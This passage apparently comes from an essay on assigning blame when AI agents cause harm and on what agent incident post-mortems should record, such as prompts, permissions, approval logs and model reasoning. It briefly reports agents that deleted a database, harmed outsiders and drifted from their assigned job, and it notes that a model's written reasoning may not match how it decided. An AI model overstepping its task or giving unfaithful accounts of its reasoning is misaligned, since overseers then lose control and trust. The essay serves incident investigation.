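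Pilots hold licences, but most people who use agents have no comparable training, which mostly weakens the case for blaming them. An aircraft maker can assume that a pilot has practised, while a vendor that sells agents to the public has to design for people who haven't. Still, an untrained user who connects an agent to a live database has chosen to do so. Taking on a job one doesn't understand can be careless, particularly when other people's data is at stake.

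Users also write their own instructions, whereas pilots mostly follow checklists that somebody else wrote and tested. This counts against the user, because a person who writes "sort it out by any means" chose those words, while a pilot with a badly placed lever had no say in where it went. But nobody prescribed the prompt, so the user did not depart from any procedure. Critics tend to invent the standard for a good prompt after the accident, when they know which sentence was missing. And the user writes only some of the instructions, since the model also receives the vendor's standing rules.

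Finally, users often bear the loss themselves. Pilots can die in their own crashes, but they also carry passengers. If an agent harms only the user's own inbox, the user owes nobody else an apology, and people may take risks with their own property. Calabresi and Hirschoff give the example of a baseball spectator who chooses a seat without a protective screen and so accepts the risk of a stray ball. The comparison works only if the user knew about the risk and had a safer option. Users who bear the loss also already have a strong reason to be careful, so blaming them adds little, while a vendor that bears none of the loss has less reason to fix the product. When the agent harms outsiders, as at PocketOS, the user's position is much more like a pilot's.

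### What a fair post-mortem should record

Applying any of these standards requires facts that most public accounts leave out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses from public sources. In 92 of them an agent failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues wanted to record how much access each agent had and whether its safeguards worked, but the sources covered both so poorly that the analysis omits them. The public record therefore doesn't show how often the complaint about permissions is justified.

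Many software companies hold "blameless" post-mortems, in which the people involved describe what they did, saw and expected without fear of punishment. Frightened people leave things out, which is also why Fitts and Jones's laboratory collected pilots' accounts anonymously. This protects individuals, but it doesn't oblige anyone to overlook a product's defects or an employer's targets, and it doesn't decide who should pay.

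*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts aviation's methods of incident investigation to AI agents. It looks for causes in the system (its training, standing instructions and surrounding software), in the context (the task, tools and information), and in the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. An unclear request is one contextual factor, so an investigator who follows this scheme must also look for causes beyond the prompt.

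Combining their recommendations with those of Wang and colleagues, Yao and Huang suggests that a fair post-mortem should contain at least the following:

- the exact text that the model had when it acted, including the prompt, every standing rule, and any summary that had replaced earlier messages
- what the user wanted and expected, in the user's own words, preferably written down before the user reads anyone else's explanation
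- the permission settings and credentials in force, who chose each, and what that person believed it allowed
- each approval request as it appeared on the screen, with the answer, the time and the number of requests that came before it
- how many actions the agent took after the last human input, and whether anyone could have stopped or reversed them
- the versions of the model and software, with enough of the settings to let investigators run the task again
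- what the vendor and the deploying organisation already knew, including earlier reports, and what they had advertised, warned about or demanded
- who bore the loss and who had to repair it
- whatever remains unknown, marked as unknown

A post-mortem should record whether anybody approved the outcome, as well as the commands. Huang imagines a log with 47 approvals, each for a plausible step, that doesn't show where the steps were leading. Yao would use the log to find where the agent left the job it had been given. In the Davos case, that was probably when the conversation turned from meetings to money.

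The file should also include the model's written reasoning, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. This reasoning is still better evidence than an apology the agent writes afterwards, because it was written before anyone knew the outcome.

Much of this material is private, and the vendor holds a lot of it. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and keeping complete logs for investigators. Investigators need to act quickly, because Anthropic's default in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some business customers arrange for vendors to store nothing. Amazon announced mandatory peer review after the Kiro outage but published none of the records outsiders would need to judge whether that was the right remedy.

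An investigation this thorough makes sense for a deleted database, but it would cost far more than the loss when an agent mistakenly orders a dozen eggs. For small losses, a vendor could automatically record the request, the action and whether the agent asked first, and count the cases. The vendor could then identify a failing confirmation step from several thousand unwanted orders, any one of which looks like a customer's oversight.
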